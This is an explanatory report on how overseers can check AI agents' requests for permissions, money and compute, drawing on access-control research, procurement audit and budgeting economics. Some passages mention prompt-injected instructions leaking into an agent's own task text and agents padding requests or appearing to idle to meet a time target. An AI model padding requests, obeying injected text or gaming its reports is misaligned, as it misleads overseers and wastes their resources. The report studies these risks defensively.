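The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, builds on OAuth. According to *Incomparable Minima*, MCP's draft specification recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more as needed. The draft also requires servers to recognise that a broad scope includes narrower ones, so that an agent with sufficient access doesn't have to request it again.

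An agent that requests permissions one at a time could get more than it would have needed if it had planned the whole task first. *Incomparable Minima* simulated this with 23,448 sequences of two to eight Google operations. A program that chose the narrowest option at each step ended up with a minimal set for the whole sequence at least 98.8% of the time. The study didn't repeat the simulation with Microsoft's broader permissions, where the results could be worse.

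In the repository example, the assistant can read the code and the build log, but GitHub rejects its attempt to upload a repair. If GitHub's reply lists write access to the code in "shop" as the missing permission, the overseer has direct evidence that read access isn't enough for the upload.

The reply doesn't show that the assistant needs to upload anything. GitHub can't detect whether the user could do it instead, or whether the build failed because of a temporary fault. A service would name the permission for deleting a repository in the same way, so the overseer still has to check that the user's task requires the operation. A badly designed or malicious tool server could also name a wider scope than the operation requires.

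### Building a policy from past use

Cloud companies sell tools that infer permissions from activity logs. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer can draft a policy from the operations an account has carried out, and Palo Alto Networks' *Achieve the principle of least privilege access* describes a similar tool that lets administrators choose how far back to look.

Suppose the coding assistant has spent three months reading issues and uploading repairs, but has never edited the files that configure builds. A policy based on its log would allow the first two operations and deny the third. In the fourth month, a build fails because its configuration specifies a type of machine that GitHub has retired. The assistant now needs to edit that configuration, but the policy doesn't allow it.

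To measure such errors, Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, build a policy from one period and test it on the next. Every permission then falls into one of four groups:

| | Account tries to use it | Account doesn't try to use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy allows it** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP): over-privilege |
| **Policy denies it** | False negative (FN): under-privilege | True negative (TN) |

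They summarise the results with two rates:

true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

A perfect policy allows everything the account tries to do (a true positive rate of 100%) and nothing the account leaves unused (a false positive rate of zero). Sanders and Yue tested their method on 4.7 million events from Amazon Web Services. By these measures, its policies had less over-privilege and less under-privilege than those from a method that assigned permissions by role.

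Both rates can hide serious errors. The true positive rate counts every attempt, so it mostly reflects frequent operations. If the assistant attempts 1,000 operations in a month and the policy blocks only the urgent change to the build settings, the rate is still 99.9%. The false positive rate covers every valid combination of user, operation, resource and circumstances, and some of Sanders and Yue's experiments had billions of these combinations. If a billion combinations are unused, a false positive rate of 0.1% means the policy allows a million of them.

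The measures also count any granted permission that goes unused as an error, including safeguards such as the right to restore a backup. Sanders and Yue can adjust how heavily their method weighs over-privilege, but a single weight applies equally to rarely used permissions that are vital and to ones that are useless.

Sparse logs make false denials much more common. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) built policies from logs that contained barely 7% of all possible requests. The policies allowed at least 40% of the future requests they should have allowed, and 80% in some cases, so they could have wrongly blocked as many as 60%. The paper presents the method as a way to help administrators, not replace them. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) cites earlier work that found no such method fully accurate without human revision.

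Logs aren't independent of the agent either, because a policy built from them makes permanent any habit of using broader tools than necessary.

### Vague tasks, sub-agents and changing plans

A vague task does not define a clear set of permissions. "Keep the 'shop' repository in good order" could justify reading, labelling, editing and deleting almost anything in it. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define excess as any action outside the minimal set for the user's task, but acknowledge that this set is often not known in advance. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) avoids the problem by having researchers list each task's permitted actions and resources by hand, which is practical for an experiment but not for everyday requests.

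Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent rewrite an unclear task before sending it to the services. For example, it could replace "follow the instructions in this file" with the instructions themselves. But the agent would then write the text that determines its own permissions, and it could copy an attacker's instructions into that text. PAuth assumes that the user carefully reviews every task before submitting it. The user would make one decision instead of many, but the evidence on approval prompts suggests that some users will accept the text without reading it.

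The same difficulty arises when an agent writes instructions for sub-agents. Suppose the user asks the coding assistant only to fix a build, and the assistant tells a sub-agent to "find similar failures and close any outdated issues". A predictor that read only this instruction would grant permission to close issues, which the user never requested. Surapani and colleagues identify sub-agents as a point where authority can drift from what the user delegated.

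One safeguard is to give a sub-agent no permission that the main agent lacks. Zhou and Zhang describe credentials that enforce this by letting the holder narrow them, but not widen them, before passing them on. This limits what the sub-agent can receive but doesn't show what it needs. A main agent that can close issues can still pass that ability to a sub-agent that only has to read them. The overseer should also compare the sub-agent's instructions with the user's original task.

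Plans also change while the agent works, and holding it to a fixed plan can make it less effective. In Ji, Wu and colleagues' tests, IsolateGPT, an earlier system that plans each task in advance and keeps applications separate, completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and raised false alarms in up to 20% of tasks that used several tools. Some of the loss may have come from separating the applications rather than from fixing the plan. Zhou and Zhang propose first authorising a limited period of exploration. The agent uses what it finds to look for a plan that fits its existing permissions, and requests more only if there isn't one.

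Even when the needed permissions are known precisely, they are hard to enforce if the service offers only broad scopes, as with GitHub's classic tokens. A gateway between the agent and the service can restrict access further. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it. A gateway for GitHub could similarly hold the classic token but forward only requests to read issues in "shop". This works only if the agent has no other route to the service, such as a token in a configuration file. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway version of Progent can't control tools built into the agent.

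### Starting narrow and widening after a failure

Every method will sometimes give an agent too few permissions or too many, so an overseer has to decide which mistake to risk. If an agent lacks a permission it needs, the task usually stops with an error that somebody can see and correct. An extra permission causes no error, so it can remain unnoticed for months. This is a good reason to start with too few, provided the agent can quickly get more.

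For the failing build, the process could work as follows:

1. The overseer uses the user's task to grant read access to "shop".
2. GitHub refuses an upload, and the runtime records the error. If the error is only a lost connection, the assistant tries again with the access it has.
3. If GitHub names a missing permission, the overseer checks whether the upload follows from the user's task and whether another way of testing the repair would work.
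4. If the assistant needs the permission, the overseer grants it for "shop" alone and for a limited time.

Progent's results support letting permissions grow during a task. The agent completed fewer tasks when the initial rules were fixed than when it could gain permissions along the way. Attacks were also more common with fixed rules, because the model could not tighten them as it learned more. The most secure of the three automatic settings allowed updates to the rules but refused any that expanded permissions.

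Being able to widen access also makes false denials less harmful. Noyan's system would fail 23 of 100 tasks if it stopped whenever a permission was missing. If it asked the user instead, each of those tasks would need at least one extra decision, far fewer than many coding agents require now. The benefit disappears if the user approves whatever the agent asks for next.

Waiting for a failure to reveal a missing permission is a poor policy when the failure does damage. If the assistant breaks a live website at night, it may need to restore the previous version before anyone is awake to grant permission. The log will rarely contain such an operation and the task description may not mention it, so the website's owner has to identify these permissions by hand and arrange emergency access in advance.

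## What can procurement audit teach about requests for money and materials?

The amount of money or materials a job needs depends on prices, quantities and luck, so nobody can publish a list of these amounts the way a service can publish the permission each operation requires. Government buyers have the same difficulty with suppliers, who usually know more than they do about what the work involves. The buyers' methods let an official check a quote without doing the supplier's work, though they catch high prices more easily than inflated quantities.

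### How officials check a quote

Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) covers negotiated contracts and their prices. The FAR Council is formally revising this part, among others, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The main methods for analyzing proposals appear in both the older text, *15.404-1 Proposal analysis techniques* (2026), and the rewritten one.

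The simplest method is price analysis, in which an official judges the total price without examining the supplier's costs. Under the older text, the preferred comparisons are with competing bids and past prices for the same or similar items. Officials can also use published price lists or a rough measure such as dollars per pound. Before relying on an old price, they have to adjust it for differences in quantity, terms and market conditions.

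In cost analysis, the official judges whether each element of the price, such as labour or materials, is necessary and reasonable, and what the contract should cost "assuming reasonable economy and efficiency". The supplier's past costs are useful evidence, but they may include waste, which the official has to keep out of the new price. Similarly, even if an agent used 50 test runs on each of its last ten repairs, a repair may need far fewer.

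Checking quantities often requires a specialist. In a technical analysis, engineers or scientists examine the materials, the hours of labour and the allowance for scrap, and judge whether the supplier needs them. Suppose a supplier quotes 1,000 hours of welding at $60 an hour. Someone who knows nothing about welding can compare $60 with local wages, but only someone who knows welding can judge whether the job needs 1,000 hours.

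The buyer can also prepare its own estimate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains how in its *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide*, last revised in 2020. According to *Implementing GAO Best Practices* (Nosbisch, 2025), a credible estimate should give a range of possible costs, cross-check the largest items, and be close to an estimate someone else made independently. It should also include a sensitivity analysis, which changes one assumption at a time to see how much the total changes.

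An overseer can use a sensitivity analysis to decide which of an agent's figures to check first. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the budget rose from $22 to $58 when the chance that an attempt works fell from one in four to one in ten. An error of a few cents in the price of a test run would change the budget much less.

Under the *FAR Overhaul*, officials normally ask for no further data if at least two suppliers are competing independently. Otherwise they look for price data in the government's own records, then from outsiders, and then from the supplier, asking for a breakdown of the supplier's costs last. An overseer who followed this order would look up the market price of a rented machine before reading the agent's explanation of it.

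### Certified data and audits after the fact

For some large contracts awarded without competition, the supplier must certify that its cost data are accurate, complete and current. The rewritten text sets the threshold at $2.5 million, but Congress has since raised it to $10 million, according to a company blog, Granted AI (2026).

The certificate covers facts, such as what the supplier paid for steel last month, but not judgements about the future, such as its forecast of next year's steel price. If errors in the certified data raised the contract price, the government can recover the overpayment with interest. If the supplier knew the data were wrong, it also owes a penalty equal to the overpayment.

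Officials may not reopen a price just because the supplier made more profit than expected or a problem it had allowed for never occurred. By the same standard, an agent that requested $22 to fix the bug and returned most of it would have done nothing wrong, provided its figures were accurate. The rules also prevent suppliers from charging for the same risk twice. If a contract allows a higher price when a particular problem occurs, the original price can't include money for that problem. An overseer could likewise give an agent a reserve for failed attempts or let it request more after they fail, but not both for the same attempts.

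The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) audits military suppliers. In fiscal year 2025 it examined $788.4 billion in contract costs and identified $5.3 billion in savings, or $7.60 for every dollar it spent, according to its *Management Discussion and Analysis*. That implies it spent about $700 million, or 9 cents for every $100 examined.

Auditors questioned far more in costs than the government saved. *DCAA Annual Report to Congress* (Reynolds, 2026) lists more than $18.8 billion in audit exceptions for the year, meaning costs that auditors challenged. This was about 2.4% of the costs examined, and savings equaled 28% of the challenged amount. The 28% is only a rough guide to how many challenges officials upheld, because some of the savings probably came from audits in earlier years. The agency also calculated the savings itself, so it had a reason to count generously, but its figures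 leave out any padding that suppliers avoided because they expected an audit.

DCAA examines riskier contracts more closely. *DCAA Built a Valuable Bench of Independent Public Accountants* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) reports that the agency had largely cleared a backlog of audits by the end of fiscal year 2018, mainly by choosing what to audit according to risk. Private accountants have since taken over some audits, and GAO found that this gave DCAA's staff more time for the riskier ones.

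### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

Audit agencies' figures can't show what suppliers would have done without audits. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment that tested this in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. An elected local team bought the materials and hired the workers, and the average project cost $8,875.

A village normally had about a 4% chance of a central government audit. After the budgets were final but before building began, officials told 283 villages that an audit was certain. Olken randomized by subdistrict, so either all the study villages in a subdistrict expected an audit or none did. The auditors would check the accounts, inspect the road and present their findings at a public meeting.

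To measure the effect, Olken needed to know what each road had really cost. A separate team visited after construction, without advance notice:

1. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in the road. They measured the sand, rocks and gravel in each hole and used the road's length and width to calculate the totals.
2. Surveyors collected three to five prices for each material from sources outside the village and used the median.
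3. They asked workers which tasks had been paid, and how much.

Olken then compared these estimates with the village's accounts, item by item. The accounts had to cover the whole grant, so stolen money would appear as a gap between the accounts and the estimates.

Some material always disappears during building, for instance when sand blows off a truck. To allow for this, Olken built four 60-metre test roads, measured everything delivered to them, and had engineers sample them later in the same way. The engineers found one cubic metre of rock for every 1.2 delivered. The test roads also showed that the official planning figures were padded. Workers finished tasks 50% to 700% faster than planners assumed, although they knew somebody was watching.

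About 27.7% of the road money was missing in villages without a guaranteed audit, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. This difference of 8.5 percentage points was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and one alternative analysis reduced it to 4.8 points. When Olken included related works such as culverts, the difference was 9.1 points and was statistically significant. The exact percentages depend on the allowance for normal losses, but that allowance was the same for both groups.

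Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than villages audited only afterwards.

Nearly all the missing money came from overstated quantities. The prices in the accounts were about right, probably because anyone can look up the price of gravel, while it is hard to tell how much went into a finished road. An overseer who checks only the prices in an agent's request would miss overstated quantities.

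### Where the waste went

The auditors didn't examine who got the jobs. In villages that were certain to be audited, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. About 30% of all households had such work. Olken suspects that officials were replacing one form of corruption with another, but notes that they might have hired relatives because they trusted them to do the job well.

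Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was missing. The auditors found at least one fault in 90% of villages, but the faults were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and rarely proved theft. Prosecutions were also rare. Audits reduced missing spending the most, to about 6%, in villages where the head faced re-election within two years.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In some villages, households received hundreds of written invitations to the meetings where the local team explained its spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending barely changed. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points. Workers had a reason to ask about their own pay, but no particular person lost money when the layer of rock was too thin.

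Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined the experiment and found that villagers' monitoring did reduce missing spending, but only where no audit was planned. A user who knows that a reviewer model also checks an agent's purchases may likewise monitor them less carefully, so two checks can be less effective than they appear.

### Why the check cost less than the road

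A government audit cost about $335, or 4% of the average road project, and prevented an estimated $468 in theft. The audit was cheap because auditors only had to inspect a finished road and its accounts.

Olken's more thorough measurements saved effort in other ways. The ten holes dug in a road opened up only 1.6 square metres of a surface that might cover 3,000. Losses measured on four test roads set the allowance used for every village. Because the accounts listed each material separately, engineers could compare the rock they found with the rock the village had reported, without judging the project as a whole.

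Auditors can dig up a road to measure how much rock went into it, but computing time leaves no physical trace. An overseer who wants to check what an agent used therefore needs the cloud provider's bill and a log that the agent can't edit. It also helps to have the agent state quantities before it starts. If it requests "100 test runs at $5 each" instead of "$500 for testing", an auditor can check both the number of runs and the price of each.

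Neither the auditors nor Olken's engineers checked whether a village needed a road. A meeting of villages had already ranked the proposals and chosen which to fund. Audits of this kind can show that a job cost too much, but somebody else has to decide whether it was worth doing.

### One agent reviewing another's requests

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices that an AI agent called Claudius ran with help from the testing company Andon Labs. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked it into discounts and free items. In the second phase, Anthropic gave it newer models and better tools. Anthropic also added another agent, Seymour Cash, as a manager that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

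Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, roughly 89% of the total. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. As in the Indonesian villages, some of the waste seems to have moved from one category to another.

Anthropic doesn't report how many of the requests were unjustified, but it doubts that the manager helped and suggests that the shop may have become profitable despite the manager. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion order months in advance, both agents were ready to agree. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

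Anthropic had more success with a fixed procedure. Before quoting for a new product, Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time. It could also see what it had paid for each item in stock, which made it less likely to sell at a loss. These simple forms of price analysis gave Claudius facts from outside its own conversation. A second agent with the same information and the same tendency to please added little. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase.

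Anthropic changed many things at once and had no control group, so the project can't show how much each change contributed. The models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, are also well behind current ones.

### A spending cap doesn't check need

Reporters at The Wall Street Journal tested another version of the shop. It started with $1,000, and the agent could later place orders of up to $80 without approval. The shop went bankrupt after the agent bought a PlayStation 5 and live fish, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*.

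An $80 limit on each order does not limit total spending, and 13 orders of $79 would have used up the whole balance. The limit also does not test whether the shop needs the items. A PlayStation costs far more than $80, so the purchase must also have got past some other control, unless the limit had changed.

Payment companies are building more detailed limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a user sign a digital "mandate" that states what an agent may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price. The seller can then verify that the user authorised the purchase. But a mandate to buy up to $200 of printer paper would authorise the purchase even if the cupboard were already full, so somebody still has to check the stock to judge whether the paper is needed.

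### Orders for synthetic DNA

Sellers of some materials check their buyers. The best-known example is companies that make DNA to order. Most of their customers are ordinary researchers, but a few sequences could help somebody cause serious harm. The US health department's 2023 guidance recommends that suppliers screen both the sequence and the customer. If a sequence raises concern, the supplier follows up before filling the order. It can ask what the DNA is for, confirm that the customer works where they claim to, and contact the institution's biosafety officer.

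The supplier relies on an institution that already knows the researcher and has its own process for approving risky work, so the supplier doesn't have to repeat or fully understand the research.

Checking a customer's account and statement of intended use is less reliable when an agent in an automated laboratory places the order. The laboratory's account may be genuine even if no scientist has seen the order, and the agent may have written the statement itself, so the statement isn't independent evidence of how the materials will be used. The supplier could instead contact a named scientist, using contact details already on file. The laboratory could also link each order to an experiment that its safety committee has approved, and block any order that doesn't match one.

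Even a perfect check that a purchase is for a legitimate use would not show that all of it is needed. A laboratory can have a good reason to use a material and still order ten times as much as it needs. The supplier has little reason to object to a large sale, so the laboratory has to check the quantity itself.

### One order from a laboratory agent

Suppose an agent runs a laboratory that tests drinking water. It requests $4,800 for 40 test kits at $120 each, and each kit performs 25 tests. The scientist in charge has approved a plan to test 200 samples three times each. An overseer could check the request as follows:

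| Method | What the overseer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price comparison | Looks up three suppliers' prices | The median is $110 |
| Item-by-item analysis | Multiplies 200 samples by three tests and adds 10% for spoilage, based on past records | 660 tests, or 27 kits |
| Stock check | Reads the inventory | Five kits are in store, leaving 22 to buy |
| Independent estimate | Gives a second program the plan and the inventory, but not the agent's request | 22 kits |
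| Competing bids | Asks suppliers to quote for 22 kits | Perhaps a price below $110 |
| Certified data | Has the agent state the stock and spoilage figures it used, and compares them with the records | The agent left out the five kits in store |
| Sampling after delivery | Counts the kits left over from a random sample of orders | Shows whether 10% for spoilage is right |

At the median price, the laboratory needs $2,420, which is $2,380 less than the agent requested. Only $400 of the difference comes from the price. The other $1,980 comes from the quantity, and the overseer calculated it from a plan and an inventory.

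Forty kits would be exactly enough to test each sample five times, and the agent might reply that five tests would give a more accurate result. That could be true and would make the extra kits useful, but the approved plan requires only three tests per sample. The overseer should not change the plan by approving the order, but the scientist can change it if the agent can show that three tests would not give the accuracy the plan demands.

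### What carries over poorly

The comparisons of price and quantity would work as well for an agent as for a firm. Record-keeping could work better, because a runtime can record every order automatically, whereas receipts were often missing in the Indonesian villages.

Competition is harder to reproduce among AI agents. The FAR requires bidders to compete independently, and suppliers of test kits do. But if the overseer asks several agents running on the same model to estimate how many kits the experiment needs, their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right. Seymour Cash's approval of Claudius's plans was weak evidence for the same reason.

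Penalties are the part of procurement audit that applies least well to AI agents. A firm that certifies false data can lose money, and the finding goes on a record that officials consult before awarding the firm another contract. In serious cases the government can bar the firm from bidding. An agent has no money of its own to lose, and its operator can replace it with a fresh copy that has no record. The operator can keep a history for each model, but an update may make that history a poor guide to how the model will behave.

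For the same reason, an announced audit may not deter an agent as it deterred village officials, who had to face their neighbours and voters. Whether a warning changes an agent's requests depends on how its developer trained it. Audits would still find errors that the overseer could correct in later orders, but at $335 each they would not be worth running on a $20 purchase. How often to audit depends partly on agents' incentives, which also depend on the limits and prices they face.

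A contract could make the company that operates the agent pay a fine for false figures. That would give the company a reason to check its agent, but it wouldn't make any single request more reliable. The overseer should therefore verify the stock and the plan before paying, since suppliers may not take opened kits back.

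## How can limits and prices make agents ask for less?

Checking the plan and the stock before every purchase isn't worthwhile when most purchases are small. An overseer can instead set limits and prices that leave an agent worse off if it asks for more than it needs. Economists first studied this problem inside companies, where headquarters holds the money and a division manager knows what a project requires but wants as much money as possible.

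### Padding or rationing

Antle and Eppen (1985), in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, distinguish two kinds of waste. Slack is money a division receives beyond the minimum its task requires. Rationing is refusing money that would have earned more than it cost. When only the manager knows the true cost, even the best budget usually produces some of both.

Suppose a task is worth $100 to the overseer and is equally likely to need $60 or $90 of computing time. The agent knows which, but it spends whatever it gets, so it always asks for $90. If the overseer grants $90, the agent always does the task and the overseer gains $10. If the overseer caps the budget at $60, the agent does the task only when $60 is enough, so the overseer gains $40 half the time, for an average of $20. The cap sometimes blocks a task worth doing, but it is the better policy whenever the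 chance that the task needs only $60 is above 25%.

A spending cap isn't necessarily too low just because an agent sometimes turns down worthwhile work for lack of money. Antle and Eppen use the same trade-off to explain why firms often require projects to return more than the market rate of interest.

Headquarters could also set a price for capital and let each division buy as much as it wants. Taggart concludes in *Capital Allocation in Multidivision Firms* that limits work better than prices when managers don't see the full consequences of their decisions for the firm, and worse when managers have valuable information that is hard to pass on. Both conditions can apply to a coding agent. It may not know that its test runs delay another team, and it may have seen evidence about a bug that would take the overseer an hour to read.

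### An account for small requests, an audit for large ones

A company can make a cap less rigid by investigating some requests. In *The Capital Budgeting Process*, Harris and Raviv (1996) studied a procedure in which headquarters sets an initial limit and a manager who asks for more may be audited. Productive projects can still get too little money and unproductive ones too much. In *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, Harris and Raviv (1998) concluded that headquarters should leave more decisions to the manager when investigations are more expensive.

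*Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) extends the procedure to a manager who makes repeated requests. Following economist Robert Townsend's 1979 work on costly verification, Malenko assumes that headquarters can pay a fixed cost to learn the truth about a request. Headquarters then does best by giving the manager an account that refills over time, and by auditing and separately funding any request above a threshold.

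For example, an agent might have a $100 account that refills at $20 a day, with a threshold of $30. It can spend $25 without asking. If it needs $60, it applies to the overseer, who audits the request and, if the need is real, pays the whole sum. The overseer does this even when the account holds enough money, because an audit costs the same whatever the sum, while a large withdrawal would leave the agent short for later tasks.

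An agent that splits the $60 into three payments of $20 avoids the audit but still drains its account. The account therefore has an advantage over the $80 limit on each order in the vending-machine experiment, which did not limit total spending.

Sometimes several agents want the same thing, such as the only free machine tonight. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman analysed this case in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014). Under the best rule, the overseer names one agent as the favourite and sets a threshold. The favourite gets the machine without a check unless another agent's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, is above the threshold. In that case, the overseer checks whichever claim has the highest net value and gives that agent the machine if the claim is true.

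No claimant gains by exaggerating under this rule. The others can win only after a check, and if the favourite wins without one, it would have won whatever it claimed. The rule also works without fines, which is useful with agents that have no money to lose.

### How often to audit

An overseer who can't afford to audit every large request can audit a random share of them. Malenko's basic model excludes random audits, but the necessary rate is easy to derive. Let g be what the agent gains by padding a request, f the penalty it pays if an audit exposes the padding, and q the share of requests that the overseer audits. An agent that pads keeps g with probability 1 − q. With probability q it loses g and pays f. Padding doesn't pay when:

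(1 − q)g ≤ qf, or q ≥ g / (g + f)

If padding gains the agent $10, the overseer needs these rates:

| Penalty | Share of requests to audit |
|---|---|
| $0 | 100% |
| $10 | 50% |
| $90 | 10% |
| $990 | 1% |

The overseer has to audit more often when agents can gain more by padding. At a penalty of $90, it has to audit 10% of requests to deter $10 of padding, but 53% to deter $100. This is another reason to concentrate audits on large requests. If audits catch padding only half the time, the overseer has to audit twice as often. With no penalty, even auditing every request would then not be enough. That may help explain why guaranteed audits didn't end the theft in the Indonesian villages, where prosecutions were rare.

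The overseer also has to commit to the audit rate in advance. Once agents stop padding their requests, audits find nothing and look like a waste of money, but if the overseer stops auditing, agents gain from padding again.

### Charging for a bad forecast

Requests can be priced so that agents do best by forecasting their needs honestly, as an alternative to punishing padding after an audit. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyses a reform that the Soviet Union began in 1971, after factory managers had been understating what they could produce to get easy targets. Under the reform, a factory chose its own target and earned a larger bonus for a higher one, but lost more for falling short of the target than it gained by exceeding it. Weitzman pointed out that the same idea could make contractors reveal what they expect a project to cost.

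For an agent's budget, an overseer could charge 2 points for each unit requested and 3 for each unit of overrun, and refund 1 for each unit left unspent. If the agent needs 100 units, its request determines what it pays:

| Request | Charge for the request | Overrun or refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | + 60 | 220 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 140 | 280 | − 40 | 240 |

The honest request is the cheapest. Underestimating by one unit costs the agent an extra point, and so does overestimating by one.

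When an agent is unsure how much it will need, requesting one more unit saves a point if it turns out to need the unit and loses a point if it doesn't. The unit is therefore worth requesting if the agent is more likely than not to need it. The best total request is the median of the amounts it might need, which has an even chance of being enough.

An overseer who wants a safer budget can change the charges. If a is the refund, b the charge for each unit requested and c the charge for each unit of overrun, with a < b < c, the agent does best when:

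chance that the request is enough = (c − b) / (c − a)

In the earlier bug-fixing example, each attempt cost $2 and had a one-in-four chance of working. With charges of 1, 2 and 3 points per attempt, the agent would request three attempts, or $6, which is enough 58% of the time. If the overseer raises the overrun charge to 21 points, the formula gives a 95% target for success, and the agent requests 11 attempts, or $22. This matches the earlier budget for a user who accepts a 5% chance of failure. The overseer sets the tolerance for failure through the charges, and the agent uses what it knows about the bug to estimate how many attempts it needs.

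The scheme rewards an agent for predicting what it will use, which may be more than it needs. An agent that plans to use 200 units on a 100-unit job can request 200, use them all and have a perfect record. It pays 400 points instead of 200, but this deters it only if it values the extra points more than the extra units. Once it has requested too much, it loses only a 1-point refund for each spare unit it uses.

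An agent could also make its forecast come true by using up whatever is left when it finishes the task. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on tasks for a set time. In 14 of 158 runs they reviewed, GPT-6 Astra appeared to finish early and then slept. A reward for accurate forecasts could encourage the same behaviour, though these runs aren't evidence of padding because the agent had been told to work for the full period.

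Weitzman also left unsolved the problem that a factory has a reason to hold back if planners raise next year's target after a good year. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to analyse this interaction over two periods, and Grigoriadis, in lecture slides, blames it for the scheme's failure in practice. The risk with agents is that an overseer cuts each budget to what the agent spent last time, which gives the agent a reason to spend its whole budget.

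### What people request on shared computers

People who use shared computing clusters usually face much worse incentives. They state in advance how much memory a job needs. If they request too little, the job may fail, but if they request too much, they often pay nothing for the excess. This is equivalent to refunding the full charge for unused memory in the forecast scheme. The formula then gives 100%, so it is best to request enough memory for the worst case.

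Users behave much as the formula predicts. At the French computing centre in *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026), jobs on the main part of the cluster reserved 95% of the memory but used 50%, and reserved 69% of the processor time but used 41%. In response, the centre allocates more memory than it has, and it rarely runs out because jobs don't all reach peak use at the same time. On the cluster in *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026), fewer than half of the jobs used at least 50% of what they had requested. The operators encourage users to base requests on their own earlier runs, since many submit similar jobs repeatedly.

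A cluster can have long queues even when much of its capacity is unused. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that over ten days, jobs on one cluster used 29% of the computing capacity of its graphics processors (GPUs), while the median wait for a job needing several GPUs was two days. These figures don't directly show that users asked for too much, because a job may need a whole GPU but keep it busy only part of the time.

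An overseer can also set limits without asking users how much they need. Google's Autopilot, which Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Autopilot*, sets limits from records of a job's earlier runs. Jobs under Autopilot left 23% of their allowance unused, compared with 46% for jobs that people managed by hand. Some of this difference could reflect which jobs moved to Autopilot first. Autopilot also cut the number of jobs badly affected by running out of memory by a factor of ten, so the smaller allowances didn't make jobs less reliable. By 2020, the jobs it managed accounted for over 48% of the computing resources Google used. The method needs data from earlier runs, which an agent's one-off task may not have.

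### Can agents forecast their own costs?

For new tasks, the overseer might have to rely on the agent's forecast. Five studies from 2026 tested how accurate these forecasts are, mostly for token use. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes and that providers bill for.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models inspect 500 coding tasks and predict how many tokens they would use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never higher than 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. Prediction is difficult partly because the same agent can spend very different amounts on the same task. The most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. For GPT-5.2, making the prediction cost less than 6% as much as doing the task, but for two older Claude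 models it cost more than twice as much as the task.

More spending didn't reliably improve results. Success peaked in runs of intermediate cost, and in the expensive runs agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. An overseer who sees an agent exceed its forecast therefore shouldn't assume that a larger budget will let it finish the job.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs to five models and asked at each step how much more they would need, or whether the task had become impossible. The tasks included managing a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated their needs more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run when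 the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Agents usually err in the other direction on time, overestimating how long tasks will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three recent models how long each of 222 tasks would take, then let them work without a limit. Forecasts were too high in 83% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Claude Fable 5.1. Typical forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found larger errors in older models, which gave human-scale estimates of minutes for tasks that took them seconds.

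Nothing rewarded these models for forecasting high or low, so the errors were probably unintentional. A forecast scheme would penalize such errors just as it would deliberate padding. An overseer can correct some of them. Sol's time forecasts were about three times too high on average for both short and long tasks, so dividing them by three should help. But a correction factor has to come from the same model and the same kind of resource, since the biases for tokens and time have opposite signs.

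A separate program can sometimes forecast an agent's token use better than the agent can. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained one on records of completed runs. At the start of coding tasks, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed by 144,000 tokens on average, only slightly less than the agent's own average error of 152,000. During the run, its average error fell to 80,000 tokens, compared with 126,000 for the agent. Ranges meant to contain the total 90% of the time did so 82.0% of the time when they came from the program and 52.7% when they came from the agent.

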